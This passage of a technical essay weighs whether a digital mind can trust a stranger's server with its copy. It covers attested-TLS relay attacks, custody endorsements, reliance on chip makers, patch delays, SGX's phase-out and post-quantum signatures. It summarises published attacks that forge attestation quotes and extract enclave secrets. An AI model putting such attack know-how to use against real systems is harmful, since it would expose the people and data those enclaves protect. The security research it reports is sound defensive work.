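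For a mind, the hard part is deciding who may approve a return to an earlier saved state. Letting the host approve it would make the protection worthless, but if only the copy could approve it, nobody could revive the copy after a crash. The original might require approval from two of three chosen friends, and also from the copy itself whenever it is running. But the friends cannot tell from a distance whether a silent copy has been destroyed or the host has only disconnected it from the network.

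The location of the counter therefore matters. If the friends revive a backup with a new device while the old device is still in the host's building, the old device keeps signing, and the two copies develop different histories. If the friends sign the inputs themselves, they can sign only for the revived copy from then on, so the old copy stops at its next input and only one history continues. With nightly backups, the revived copy loses at most a day. But if the friends mistakenly believed the old copy had stopped, they have permanently cut off a copy that was still running.

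## Which machine is answering, and who has physical control of it

Premise 6 is that the verifier is talking to the machine it means to check. Whether this holds depends on where the encrypted connection ends, because a host can pass the original's questions on to another machine. Physical control of the answering machine also matters, because attacks such as TEE.fail work for anyone who can open the case.

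### Tying a quote to a connection

Most software communicates over TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, and a digital mind would probably use it too to stay in touch with its copy. TLS begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on a secret over a connection that anyone can read.

In a toy version, both sides know the numbers 5 and 23. They divide every result by 23 and keep the remainder. The original picks the secret number 3 and sends the remainder of 5³, which is 10. The loader picks the secret number 7 and sends the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17. The original then computes 17³, the loader computes 10⁷, and both get 14. Somebody who saw only the 10 and the 17 could find the 14 by trial and error here, but not with the huge numbers that real TLS uses.

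The host can defeat this by placing itself between the two. It picks its own number, 4, and sends both sides the remainder for 5⁴, which is also 4. It now shares the secret 18 with the original and the secret 8 with the loader, so it can decrypt each message, read it and encrypt it again for the other side. A website prevents this by signing the handshake with a long-term key that a certificate ties to the website's name, but a loader that has just started has no such certificate.

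*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two forms of attested TLS, Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard. In both, the server sends a quote in place of the usual certificate and signs the handshake with a fresh key. The client learns what software is running but doesn't check whose server it is, so an attacker can divert the connection to any server in the world that runs the same software in an enclave.

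Diverting a connection to a sound enclave may do little harm. The IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) describes the dangerous case, in which an attacker controls the network and has the attestation key of a single machine anywhere. The attacker can then redirect a connection meant for a particular provider to that compromised machine. The original could therefore choose its host with great care and still send its mind to somebody else's machine.

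### Seven bindings that failed

In a relay attack, the quote comes from a genuine enclave on one machine, but the encrypted connection ends at another. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) tests seven ways of preventing this by including data from the handshake in the quote. It uses ProVerif, a program that checks mathematically whether an attacker who controls the network can break a protocol.

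All seven bindings failed. Four used a single item: the client's TLS nonce, a separate nonce for attestation, a value that TLS derives early in the handshake, or the server's fresh public key. The other three combined these items.

Slides by Sardar (2026) show how two of the attacks work. If the quote contains only a nonce, the attacker forwards the nonce to a genuine enclave and returns the enclave's quote. If the quote contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key to sign the handshake in the enclave's place.

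The running case used one of the failed combinations, since the loader's quote contained a hash of a nonce and the loader's public key. This does limited damage there, because the original encrypted K directly with that public key. The host needs the private key to read K, and if it has that key, no protocol can stop it. The weakness matters more for the conversation that follows, because if the original and the copy rely on the same key for months, the host has months in which to obtain it.

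How likely such a leak is depends on which causes one counts. Sakurai argues that it would take a physical attack, but sets aside bugs in the enclave's own program and unknown flaws in the processor. Sardar and colleagues add another cause, bad random numbers. Software inside the virtual machine usually generates these keys, and if the host clones or rewinds that software's random number generator, two enclaves may generate the same key. Some AMD Zen 5 processors also had a flaw that made them return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. The researchers don't claim that this flaw has broken any attested connection.

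The first product they reported was Cocos AI, a system for running AI in enclaves. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* lists every version from 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable, on both AMD's and Intel's designs. Cocos AI also had a simpler bug on AMD machines, where it could accept a quote whose extra data field was empty, so the quote wasn't tied to any connection. Other affected products include several from Privasys, Contrast from Edgeless Systems, and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, which SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) names. Privasys changed its design in September 2026, when the researchers still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable.

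The flaw has an official severity score of 7.5 out of 10, against 5.9 for Fabricked and 5.3 for BadRAM. WireTap and TEE.fail have no score, so the comparison leaves out the attacks that matter most when the host owns the machine. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a vendor's blog post, accepts their findings but argues that the flaw is in one way of building a protocol, not in the hardware or remote attestation itself. That seems right, since the researchers recommend a different protocol.

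They want developers to finish the handshake first and attest afterwards. By then each side has computed the session's secret, and the enclave can put a hash of a value derived from it into the quote. In the toy example, the host shares the secret 18 with the original and 8 with the loader. The loader's quote would contain a hash based on 8, but the original would expect one based on 18 and end the connection. The host would fail this check even if it knew the loader's signing key.

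*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another way to tie the quote to the current connection. Its design, TL-SLatch, attests that the server's half of the key exchange (the 17 in the example) came from inside the protected environment. An ordinary certificate separately proves whose service it is.

Neither repair helps against a stolen attestation key, since a forger can write the expected hash into the quote. Attesting after the handshake doesn't prevent diversion either, because if the host forwards the whole connection untouched to a genuine enclave in another building, both ends compute the same secret and every check passes. An IETF draft on use cases therefore calls for tying quotes to an identifier that the infrastructure provider gives the machine.

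### From a chip to its custodian

SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and CCA all give the verifier an identifier unique to the processor, but the identifier doesn't show whose building the processor is in. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives an example from Google's cloud. Google publishes the firmware for its TDX machines, so the engineer at Ritual who wrote the post could run it on a server in a basement. Nothing in the resulting quote would distinguish it from one made in Google's data centre.

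A custody endorsement is a signed statement of which organisation has physical control of a particular processor. TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026, is about the simplest version. An organisation reads the identifier from each of its servers and signs a certificate for it. The verifier checks the quote as usual, then compares the identifier in the quote or its certificates with the one the organisation signed.

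This also limits what a thief can do with a stolen attestation key. The chip maker's certificates tie each key to its chip, so a quote forged with a key from the thief's own server carries an identifier that no respectable organisation has signed. If each processor has a one in a million chance of having leaked its key, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% for a verifier that accepts only 10,000 endorsed processors, compared with 63% for one that accepts a million processors.

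Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work similarly. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines the endorsement as a signed link between a platform's identifier and its owner's name. The signer need not be the owner, and the verifier has to decide independently which signers to trust. So the stranger could endorse their own machine, and a verifier that accepted the endorsement would be relying only on the stranger's word.

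An endorsement can also go out of date. Endorsements made with Intel's tool last five years by default, and the format has no way to revoke a single one. Suppose a data centre endorses a server for five years and sells it after one. For the next four years, the buyer can keep the server in their garage and still present a valid endorsement. Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset when a machine changes hands, which gives it a new identifier and makes the old endorsement useless. If the seller forgets, a dishonest buyer won't do it. The issuer can still revoke its own signing certificate, but that cancels every endorsement that depends on it. TEE Anchor, by contrast, lets an organisation revoke machines one at a time.

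An AMD quote can identify who has custody of the machine, through the optional signing key that identifies the cloud company instead of the chip. Sakurai notes that AMD seems to intend the key only for cloud companies, so a university or charity that wanted to guard minds probably couldn't use it.

*Proof of Cloud* describes Data Center Execution Assurance, a design that adds evidence from the machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The enclave's quote authenticates the TPM's signing key, the cloud company certifies the TPM, and the verifier checks that the quote and the TPM's evidence show the same start-up software. This prevents an attacker from combining a quote from one machine with TPM evidence from another. When a customer rents a whole physical server, the design can also measure the hypervisor, which schemes based only on chip identifiers do not check. The drawback is that the design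 relies on a second security chip, which can have flaws.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance is a separate project, despite the similar name. It is building a public registry that links processors to the buildings they are in. zkVerify (2025), one of its members, says several members check and sign each entry, so that no one group can change the registry alone. At the first level, people visit a server to check that it is where its provider says it is. Someone could move the server the day after the visit, and the alliance plans a further level with continuous monitoring.

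| Scheme | What someone signs | Whom the original must also trust | Measured delay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider keys | The quote itself, under the company's key | The cloud company | Not reported | Available to registered cloud companies |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The platform's identifier and its owner's name | The signer and the owner | Not reported | Draft format; Intel is releasing tools |
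| Data Center Execution Assurance | The machine's start-up record, and a certificate for the TPM | The data centre and the TPM | About 550 ms, or 300 ms with a virtual TPM | Prototype on Google's cloud |
| Proof of Cloud registry | A chip's identifier and its location | The alliance's members and the data centre | Not reported | Early; inspections by people |
| TEE Anchor | The chip's identifier | The organisation that signs | 5–8 ms | Public prototype |

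Even a 550-millisecond delay is negligible next to the day or more that decrypting a human-sized mind might take.

Many developers seem to be waiting for Intel's scheme. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a notice on Intel's support forum, Benny_Intel announced a first tool for extracting the identifiers. Google has begun to offer its own check. According to Flashbots, anyone can look up a processor's identifier in Google's public registry with one web request and learn whether the machine belongs to Google. Flashbots would prefer Intel's endorsements, which any hosting company could issue, but has built Google's check into its software because that check already works. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how customers can use the registry.

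Microsoft also certifies that a virtual machine is running in its cloud, and some blockchain networks already rely on this. Secret Network, which WireTap's researchers had joined with a forged quote, now lets machines in Microsoft's cloud join automatically, while other machines need a vote or a place on an approved list. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so, rather than accepting a valid quote from anyone.

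### A stranger with a landlord

If the stranger keeps the machine at home, no reputable data centre will give it a custody endorsement, and the original can treat the missing endorsement as a reason to refuse. This protects the original, but it doesn't answer the first question, which was whether the original could trust a machine that the stranger controls.

A reader of the Ritual engineer's post raised much the same objection, asking whether the post meant that enclaves don't work and people should just trust the big cloud companies. The engineer replied that enclaves fail when an attacker has physical control of the machine, and that a data centre prevents this.

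That reply works best when the stranger is a tenant, for example one who rents a whole server from a large data centre and installs their own hypervisor. The enclave protects the copy from the stranger's software. The data centre controls the building, and its locks and guards keep the stranger away from the memory wires. The original no longer has to trust the stranger, which was the purpose of attestation, but it has to trust the data centre.

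Even this arrangement depends on the enclave withstanding software attacks. Two of the 2026 attacks on AMD, BreakFAST and Staleus, require control of only the hypervisor, which a tenant has if they install their own. That tenant could forge the copy's measurement from another country while the custody endorsement remained accurate. The original would also need to check for AMD's latest fixes, or insist on a scheme that measures the hypervisor too.

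Relying on a company to guard a machine also requires less trust than giving it a mind it can read. If the enclave works as designed, an employee who wants to steal the mind has to attach a device to a guarded server instead of copying the memory with a few commands.

*Proof of Cloud* argues that this kind of trust is justified because a cloud company that attacked its own customers' machines would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain. Dionna Glaze, who worked on enclave firmware at Google, made a similar point in a remark that the Ritual engineer quotes. She thought that trying to eliminate all trust in the host was a mistake, and that the technology's real use was to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

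The economic argument depends on what a mind is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that exposure would cost the company $10 billion and a theft has a 1% chance of being discovered. The expected loss is then $100 million. That is probably more than most customers' data would fetch, but a skilled mind might be worth more, because the thief could put a thousand copies of it to work for years. Fear of losing its reputation might therefore deter a company from stealing a bank's records but not from stealing a mind. The chance of exposure may also be low, since a stolen copy can run in secret on computers unconnected to the data centre.

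### Insiders, deliveries and court orders

An employee has less to lose than the company does, and might attach an interposer if nobody was watching. A less noticeable method is to tamper with the software that the host supplies to the virtual machine.

BadAML, an attack from 2024, used ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware it has. The tables can contain small programs, which the operating system runs with access to all its memory, including the encrypted part. Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on SEV-SNP. The Ritual engineer warns that one insider with enough privileges might be able to use such a method on a cloud company's machines. The company's custody of the machines doesn't prevent this, because the insider works for the company. The original could remove support for these programs from the copy's operating system, or use TDX firmware that includes the tables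 in the runtime measurements and reject any unrecognised tables.

Someone might also have tampered with the server before the data centre received it. An attacker who had the server for an hour in a warehouse could extract its provisioning key and then send the server on. The data centre would endorse the chip in good faith, and the attacker could then work from anywhere to forge quotes that matched the endorsement. Sakurai leaves this threat outside TEE Anchor's scope and makes the organisation responsible for its own suppliers. A factory reset on arrival would help with Intel's endorsements, since quotes forged under the old identifier would no longer match, but it would not remove a hidden interposer like DDRop's.

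A government may not need to hide anything. The Ritual engineer points to national security letters, with which US agencies can demand records from a company and forbid it to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. Such letters cover only certain kinds of records, such as who holds an account, so a demand for a mind would probably take a court order, but courts can require secrecy too. A company under such an order could change the hypervisor, the firmware updates or the network around the enclave. Its reputation would be a weaker safeguard than usual, because it would be obeying the law and nobody could report it openly. (Governments might also compel the chip maker, which a custody endorsement does nothing about.)

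The original could look for a custodian in a country whose courts it trusts, or use several custodians in different countries. The Ritual engineer observes that spreading the work protects integrity but weakens confidentiality. If three companies run the same program on the same inputs, one honest company can reveal that another has altered the results. But each company also holds the secret, so a court order or dishonest employee at any one of them can expose it. Splitting the computation so that no company has the whole secret would avoid this, but it would be much slower and use much more network traffic. Running a mind at three companies would also mean three copies living through the same days, two of them only to check the third.

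## Relying on a chip maker for as long as the mind runs

A custody endorsement names the organisation that guards a processor, but the quote still depends on the processor's maker. So far, the threats to premise 2, that only genuine hardware can sign a quote, have come from thieves who extract keys. The chip maker certified those keys and may not need to extract any to break this premise.

### What the maker holds

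Each SGX processor computes its provisioning key from the provisioning secret. Intel keeps a copy of that secret and vouches for the key with its own root key. *SinClave* (2023) describes a second secret, the seal key, which the processor generates itself and Intel does not know. The keys that enclaves use to encrypt data saved to disk depend on the seal key.

We can infer in a few steps what Intel could do with these secrets. With its copy of a provisioning secret, it could compute that processor's provisioning key and forge quotes for a machine it has never had access to. With the root key, it could certify a processor that does not exist. The original's checks would pass in both cases. But if the loader had saved K to the host's disk, Intel probably could not recover K from a copy of the disk alone, because Intel lacks the seal key. No public evidence suggests that Intel has ever forged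 a quote.

A back door in the chip is more speculative. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) distinguishes trusting the maker to have designed the chip as it claims from trusting the factory to have built that design. A factory could secretly alter the chip, perhaps without the designer's knowledge. Outsiders would have trouble ruling this out, since Intel does not disclose SGX's microcode, as *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) notes.

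A government could order a maker to use any of these powers. An order to Intel could affect every machine with an Intel processor, not just those in one data centre. A forged quote isn't enough to obtain the mind, because somebody also has to receive the original's reply. In the running case, the stranger would receive it, and with Intel's help would need no interposer or technical skill.

The original cannot avoid this by using more chip makers, because a mind that runs on Intel processors and Nvidia graphics processors depends on both companies at once. Suppose each company has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing its keys or losing control of them. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one failure is about 3% with one company and 6% with two.

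### Repairing a break

When researchers find a flaw in SGX, Intel usually writes new microcode and raises the processor's security version number. The processor computes its keys from this number, so an updated machine gets new ones. The updated machine can still compute the keys for lower versions, so an enclave can read files it saved before the update. A machine that has not updated cannot compute the keys for the higher version. Finally, Intel's attestation service stops reporting machines with the old version as fully trusted, a step Intel calls TCB recovery.

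Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues (2022), in *SGX.Fail*, measured how long the first part takes. On the SGX machines they studied, the processor computed its attestation keys before the operating system started, so the new microcode had to arrive in a BIOS update from the motherboard's manufacturer. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and looked for the fixes to six SGX flaws. The typical manufacturer took 52 days after a flaw became public to release a fix for half its products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. Microsoft shipped half of the fixes through Windows within a week, but those updates loaded too late to restore a machine's attestation status. Intel has since added a way for operating systems to raise the version number on newer server platforms.

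Suppose the power fails at the stranger's building the day after such a disclosure, and the copy needs K to restart. If the original insists on a repaired machine, the copy may have to stay off for two months. Otherwise, the original must send K to a machine with a publicly known flaw.

CyberLink, which makes the film player PowerDVD, had chosen to send disc-decryption keys to SGX machines that Intel reported as out of date, presumably because few of its customers would install a BIOS update to watch a disc. Van Schaik and colleagues used Foreshadow, by then a four-year-old attack, to take an attestation key from an unpatched laptop processor. They forged a quote with it, and CyberLink's server sent them the disc-decryption keys.

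### Trusted for months after disclosure

In 2022, even a strict verifier could have trusted a vulnerable machine. Two months after ÆPIC Leak became public on 9 August, Intel's attestation service still reported vulnerable machines as fully trusted. Intel had planned to start rejecting unpatched machines on 7 March 2023. After Van Schaik and colleagues contacted the company, it moved the date to 29 November 2022 for some machines and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops. According to the researchers' website, SGX.Fail, Intel may delay rejecting unpatched machines to give manufacturers time to update them.

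The researchers bought an affected HPE server and joined Secret Network's main network with it. The network checked the server's attestation and sent it the secret seed, which the researchers then extracted. The network had used the same seed since its launch in 2020, so they could have decrypted every private transaction in its history, though they tested this only on their own transactions.

Secret Network stopped admitting new machines on 4 October, eight weeks after the flaw became public. The freeze did not protect against machines that had already joined, because their operators could extract the seed from the encrypted file on disk at any later time. Joining had taken no expertise. Secret's developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. SGX.Fail adds that a careful attacker could have prepared a machine without appearing in those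 records, and that nobody can know whether anyone did.

An original that released K in September 2022 would have been in the same position if its loader saved K to disk. The stranger could have left the BIOS as it was, kept the encrypted file and learned the attack years later. Secret Network moved to a new seed for future transactions but had to treat past transactions as exposed. Van Schaik and colleagues recommend using several keys instead of one master key. A copy could do this by encrypting each night's save with a fresh key and erasing the old keys, but a single stolen save would still contain the whole mind.

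### Revoked keys that still pass

An update is of little use once a thief has a machine's provisioning key. The maker has to revoke the key's certificate by adding it to a signed list, and verifiers have to fetch that list. After TEE.fail, which took such keys by watching encrypted memory, Intel asked verifiers to use lists refreshed after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, 12 days after the disclosure. Intel warned that the sample verification tool supplied with the researchers' demonstration bot would keep accepting the bot's forged quotes because the tool contained an older list.

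The same thing can happen to an original that lets the host supply the list along with the certificates, because last month's list still has a valid signature from Intel. The original should fetch the list itself and reject any list more than a few days old. Even then, Intel can revoke only the keys it knows about, and it knew about these because the researchers had published a bot that used them.

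Recovering a machine is separate from rejecting its quotes. A factory reset should give a new root secret to servers that generate theirs during first setup, and those servers then have to register with Intel again. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum, Elod asked for the official steps and how long they take. Elod pointed out that somebody could have extracted the key from a second-hand processor years before its new owner installed it, and asked whether a reset followed by a physical inspection and a locked enclosure would be enough. The thread shows no reply.

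If the factory burned the leaked secret into fuses, there may be no repair. *T-Edge* (2024), a design for small computers outside data centres, notes that a device with no spare fuses cannot receive a new secret. If a device keeps its secret in battery-powered memory instead, its maker can erase the secret and write a new one.

### The end of SGX

On 9 October 2026 Intel announced that its Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last with SGX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s and concentrate on TDX. Earlier, when Intel dropped SGX from consumer processors, it told server customers that the technology was "full steam ahead" on Xeon.

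SGX appeared in 2015 and will have lasted about 16 years. At that rate, a mind that wanted to run for 80 years would need five such designs in a row and would have to move four times.

A mind can be sealed to an SGX machine, meaning that only this machine can decrypt the K saved on its disk. Such a mind doesn't stop when Intel's support ends, because the seal key is still in the processor and the loader can still use it. But Intel will no longer fix new flaws, so a host who waits will probably get one to exploit. The processor will also wear out eventually, and then nobody can recover anything sealed to it unless the original or a friend has kept a copy of K elsewhere.

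New quotes from the machine could become hard to check, because verifiers depend on Intel's online services for certificates and current revocation lists. Intel changes these services even for designs it still sells. Scott_R_Intel announced in *Intel® SGX PCS API versions 2 and 3* that two older versions of the certificate service would close on 13 May 2026. An original paused before then might wake to find that its verification program can no longer fetch what it needs.

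TDX is affected too, since an SGX enclave currently signs TDX quotes. Processors after Diamond Rapids will need another way to sign them. Antipov (2026) mentions in *Конец эпохи SGX*, a Russian news report on the announcement, that Intel is improving TDX attestation, but gives no details of a replacement.

### Moving to another design

Intel has published a guide for moving SGX software to TDX. Antipov notes that the two protect different things, so organisations that use SGX to check particular pieces of software will have to rethink their security. For a hosted mind, the move could go as follows.

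1. Programmers rebuild the mind's software as a TDX virtual machine. The original or its friends inspect the result and sign its measurement. They have more to inspect than before, because the virtual machine includes an operating system.
2. A loader starts on the new machine, makes a key pair and requests a quote. The old enclave checks this quote, since it is now the party giving a mind away.
3. The copy pauses. The old enclave encrypts the copy's final state with a new key, then encrypts that key with the new loader's public key.
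4. The new loader decrypts the state, checks it and confirms that it has arrived, but does not start it.
5. The old enclave erases its own copy of the mind and signs a statement that it has done so.
6. The new loader receives the statement and starts the copy.

The order of the last three steps matters. If the old enclave erased the mind before step 4, a lost message could destroy it. If the new loader started the mind before step 5, two copies could be running.

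In step 2, the old enclave needs a current revocation list and the correct date, and it gets both through the host. A friend could instead check the quote and send the enclave a signed answer to its nonce. Step 5 also has a weakness, because the host may have kept an earlier encrypted save that the old loader could start again. To prevent this, the friends who keep the copy's counter should record the move, and the old loader should refuse to start any save without asking them.

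TDX has a built-in procedure for moving a running virtual machine, but only to another TDX machine. *TDX Live Migration*, a set of engineering notes, describes how the source machine sends memory while the virtual machine is still running, then stops it for a "blackout". During the blackout, the source sends the registers and any memory that changed after it was first sent. Moving between designs would take longer because nobody has built an equivalent procedure. Even the built-in version is hard to get right. Google found several new vulnerabilities when it reviewed the TDX release that supports live migration.

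The copy should move to a new enclave while its old one is still secure. If the host has already read the copy's memory, the new enclave will protect the copy that moved, but the host will still have another.

### Signatures that have to last for decades

Quotes from SGX and TDX have been signed with ECDSA. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could compute an ECDSA private key from the public one. Anyone with such a computer would need only Intel's root certificate, which is public, to compute the root private key and certify any machine.

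D'Onghia and Lioy warn that attackers can collect signatures now and attack them once quantum computers exist. This seems less serious than it sounds for the key-release exchange. An original that checked a quote and its nonce in 2026 loses nothing if someone forges a 2026 quote in 2045, because it has already made its decision. The forger can only deceive people who still accept ECDSA in 2045.

The encryption in the same exchange is a bigger worry. The original encrypts K with the loader's public key, and the host can record that message. If the loader used an elliptic-curve or RSA key, someone with a quantum computer could recover K from the recording decades later and decrypt the mind as it was when it left home. The original chooses the loader's software, so it can prevent this today, without waiting for Intel, by having the loader use ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant method for sending keys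 that the US standards institute NIST has finalised.

For signatures, the choice is less settled. The figures for the newer methods below come from D'Onghia and Lioy.

| Method | Signature size | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA (256-bit) | 64 bytes | A large quantum computer would break it |
| FN-DSA | 666–1,280 bytes | Needs precise floating-point hardware; NIST had not published the standard by January 2026 |
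| ML-DSA | 2,420–4,627 bytes | Relies on newer, less-studied mathematics |
| LMS and XMSS | 2,500–12,000 bytes | The signer must never use the same part of its key twice |
| SLH-DSA | 7,856–49,856 bytes | Slow to sign |

Signature size hardly matters for a mind of 10¹⁵ bytes. The signature schemes LMS and XMSS would be risky inside an enclave on someone else's machine, because the host could make the signer reuse part of its key by restoring it to an earlier state. D'Onghia and Lioy recommend them for signing firmware, which the maker does on its own premises. For attestation, they want systems that can switch from one algorithm to another.

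Intel set out a plan in 2022 to adopt quantum-resistant cryptography by 2030, and Intel (2026) calls itself the first processor company to put "Post-Quantum Ready Cryptography" in its platforms. That claim is about the platform in general, so the machines may not sign their quotes with a post-quantum method. Antipov reports that post-quantum support for TDX is still in progress. Intel software generates the attestation key on SGX and TDX machines, so an update could in principle change the algorithm on existing processors, but every certificate up to the root would also have to change.

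Newer algorithms can fail too. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a method for sending keys that NIST was still considering as a quantum-resistant standard. Their attack does not affect ECDSA or any method in the table, but it gives a mind with plans for the next few decades another reason not to depend permanently on one algorithm.

A copy that carries the maker's root public key, or a friend's, will eventually have to replace it. Usually the old key signs the new one. The copy has to make the change while the old signature algorithm is still secure, because anyone who can forge its signatures can send the copy a new key of their own.

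## Whether the record of attacks rules enclaves out

A mind that hopes to run for decades will probably live through many more attacks like those since Foreshadow in 2018. A pessimist could turn that record into an argument:

1. Researchers have broken every widely used enclave design.
2. Later designs will be similar in the ways that matter.
3. One breach can cost a mind everything.
4. So a mind should not rely on enclaves.

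### How bad the record is

The pessimist is right about SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. No one has published a comparable break of Arm's CCA, but few researchers have had a chip with CCA to attack. *RealmEye* (2026), a paper on monitoring Arm's protected virtual machines, mentions a project that runs modified firmware on cheap Arm boards without CCA hardware. This could expose bugs in the firmware, but not flaws in the CCA hardware.

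Intel and AMD could exclude WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop from the count because they are physical attacks, but that would not make the original any safer, since the stranger can still attach a device to the memory.

Counting attacks exaggerates the danger in one respect, because researchers write papers about successful attacks and not about servers that stayed secure. Most of the published attacks happened in laboratories, on the researchers' own machines, and the chip makers then fixed many of the flaws. A design that researchers have broken five times in ten years may still have been safe to use on most days.

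Patches are less reassuring for a mind than for a company. Suppose dishonest hosts know of an unpatched attack for one month in every year. A one-hour job has about a one in twelve chance of running in that month, but a mind that runs all year is certain to be running then. Patches also can't change the memory encryption in processors that people already own.

### Whether later designs will be similar

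Some recent attacks closely resemble earlier ones. XCA describes Mior as corrupting the routing inside AMD's chips "yet again". *SKYFALL* relied partly on gaps in AMD's fixes for a flaw disclosed in 2025. Intel is dropping SGX to focus on TDX, which uses the same kind of memory encryption. Tom's Hardware reports that TDX will gain quantum-resistant cryptography and trusted connections to devices, but neither would restore freshness.

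Enclave designs have improved in response to attacks. Asad and colleagues list four things a hypervisor could do to a virtual machine's encrypted memory under the first two versions of AMD's SEV technology, SEV and SEV-ES: swap one page for another, restore old contents, make two addresses lead to the same page, or overwrite a page with garbage. Neither version had any defence against these. SEV-SNP added the page-ownership table to prevent all four, so attackers now have to defeat the table first. They have done so several times, but it takes more work than before.

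Several of the worst attacks also follow from one engineering decision, which chip makers could reverse. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues described dropping the integrity tree from server SGX as a trade-off between performance and security. Among the attacks the tree had stopped, they listed one in which software changes a memory module's settings so that writes don't last. Five years later, DDRop achieved much the same thing with a small circuit board. Intel did keep freshness protection on the link between two processors in one server, where it does not require a tree covering the whole memory.

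*Toleo* (Dong, Rosenblum and Narayanasamy, 2024) estimates the overhead of restoring freshness to a large server's whole memory. Its design restores the counters from early SGX, which hid repeated values and let the processor detect old data, but not the tree that protected those counters.

Toleo keeps the part of each counter needed for freshness in a separate memory device with its own small processor. Both are in one sealed package, connected to the main processor by an encrypted link, so an attacker would have to get inside the package to restore an old counter. Because programs tend to write to neighbouring blocks equally often, Toleo usually needs only 12 bytes for a 4-kilobyte page, while early SGX needed 448 for its lowest layer of counters alone.

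Toleo's design lets 168 gigabytes of special memory protect 28 terabytes of ordinary memory in a rack of four servers. In simulations, encrypting memory and checking it for changes slowed programs by an average of 18%. Checking that the data was fresh, rather than an old copy put back by an attacker, usually added 1–2% more, although it slowed one database-like program by a further 11%. A mind of 10¹⁵ bytes would need about 36 such racks. Toleo exists only as a simulation, and its designers assume that nobody can tap the wires inside the sealed package.

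If a check fails, a processor with Toleo destroys its enclaves and shuts down. A host could trigger this deliberately to kill the running copy, but it could also do that by cutting the power.

*SecDDR* (2022) proposes a way to check memory for changes and old data with less overhead, but it does not change the encryption method. If it were added to today's servers, an observer could probably still recognise repeated values, which is how TEE.fail worked. Toleo should stop both TEE.fail and DDRop, but it would not have stopped Foreshadow or Skyfall, which read data that the processor had already decrypted.

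### Proofs and open chips

Another way to improve enclaves is formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification in every case. Arm's CCA has had the most work of this kind. Researchers have proved that a version of its firmware matches its specification, and that the specification keeps protected virtual machines confidential and intact. Their proof assumes that an attacker can't physically reach the machine. Because relying on one tool can miss bugs, Wu, Xiong and colleagues checked part of the firmware with another and found places where the code failed its specification (*Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, 2024).

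A proof can also leave out the stage at which an attack happens. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026) checks a mathematical model of AMD's design, but assumes that a trusted cloud provider has already set up the machine correctly, including the security co-processor. Fabricked and Mior both attack during set-up, which the stranger carries out in the running case. The verified model also describes AMD's specification, not the finished chip, so it would miss a flaw like Skyfall's.

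Ordinary reviews find flaws too. Weerasena and colleagues report that Google's reviewers considered 81 possible ways to attack TDX and confirmed ten flaws, though such a review can't rule out others.

Proofs are easier for small, open designs. *ACE* (2025) describes an open-source design for devices with RISC-V processors, whose instruction set anyone may use. It is meant for safety-critical systems, where regulators sometimes want mathematical proof. Its developers keep it small because proofs tend to grow much faster than code. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds*, an essay on Substack, predicts that language models and formal verification will make hacking prohibitively hard, which would leave physical devices as the main weakness.

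*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the Trustless TEE Initiative's work on physical security. The initiative wants chips with public designs that people can inspect after manufacture without destroying them. Instead of storing the signing key, the chip would derive it each time from tiny random differences in its own silicon, which probing would tend to destroy. When a reader objected to calling it "physically impossible" to extract such a key, the post's author agreed and changed the wording. The signing part alone is a four-year programme, and the full processor still needs a feasibility study.

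So the pessimist is probably right about the designs a mind could use in the next few years, but has much weaker grounds for predictions about designs in 2050. A mind that doesn't yet need a host has some reason to wait.

### What a small yearly risk adds up to

The pessimist's third premise, that one breach can mean losing everything, is true at least of leaks, because nobody can make a leaked mind secret again. So it matters a lot how long the mind stays in the enclave. If a serious break has the same chance p each year, independently of other years, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

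| Yearly chance of a serious break | No break in 1 year | In 10 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.2% | 99.8% | 98% | 90% |

Nobody knows the real yearly chance of a break. Suppose 1% and 9% are equally likely to be the true figure. The average is still 5%, but the chance of 50 years without a break is now about 31%, nearly four times what it would be if the yearly chance were known to be 5%. Almost all of that 31% comes from the case where the true figure is 1%.

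Even if the chance of a serious break is 5% a year, a one-week visit has only about a 0.1% chance of coinciding with the start of one. If nobody has broken in by the end of the week and the loader then erases K and the copy's memory, a host who later learns of a new attack has only an encrypted file to try it on. The pessimistic argument is therefore much stronger against living in an enclave than against visiting one.

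### Three hosts instead of one

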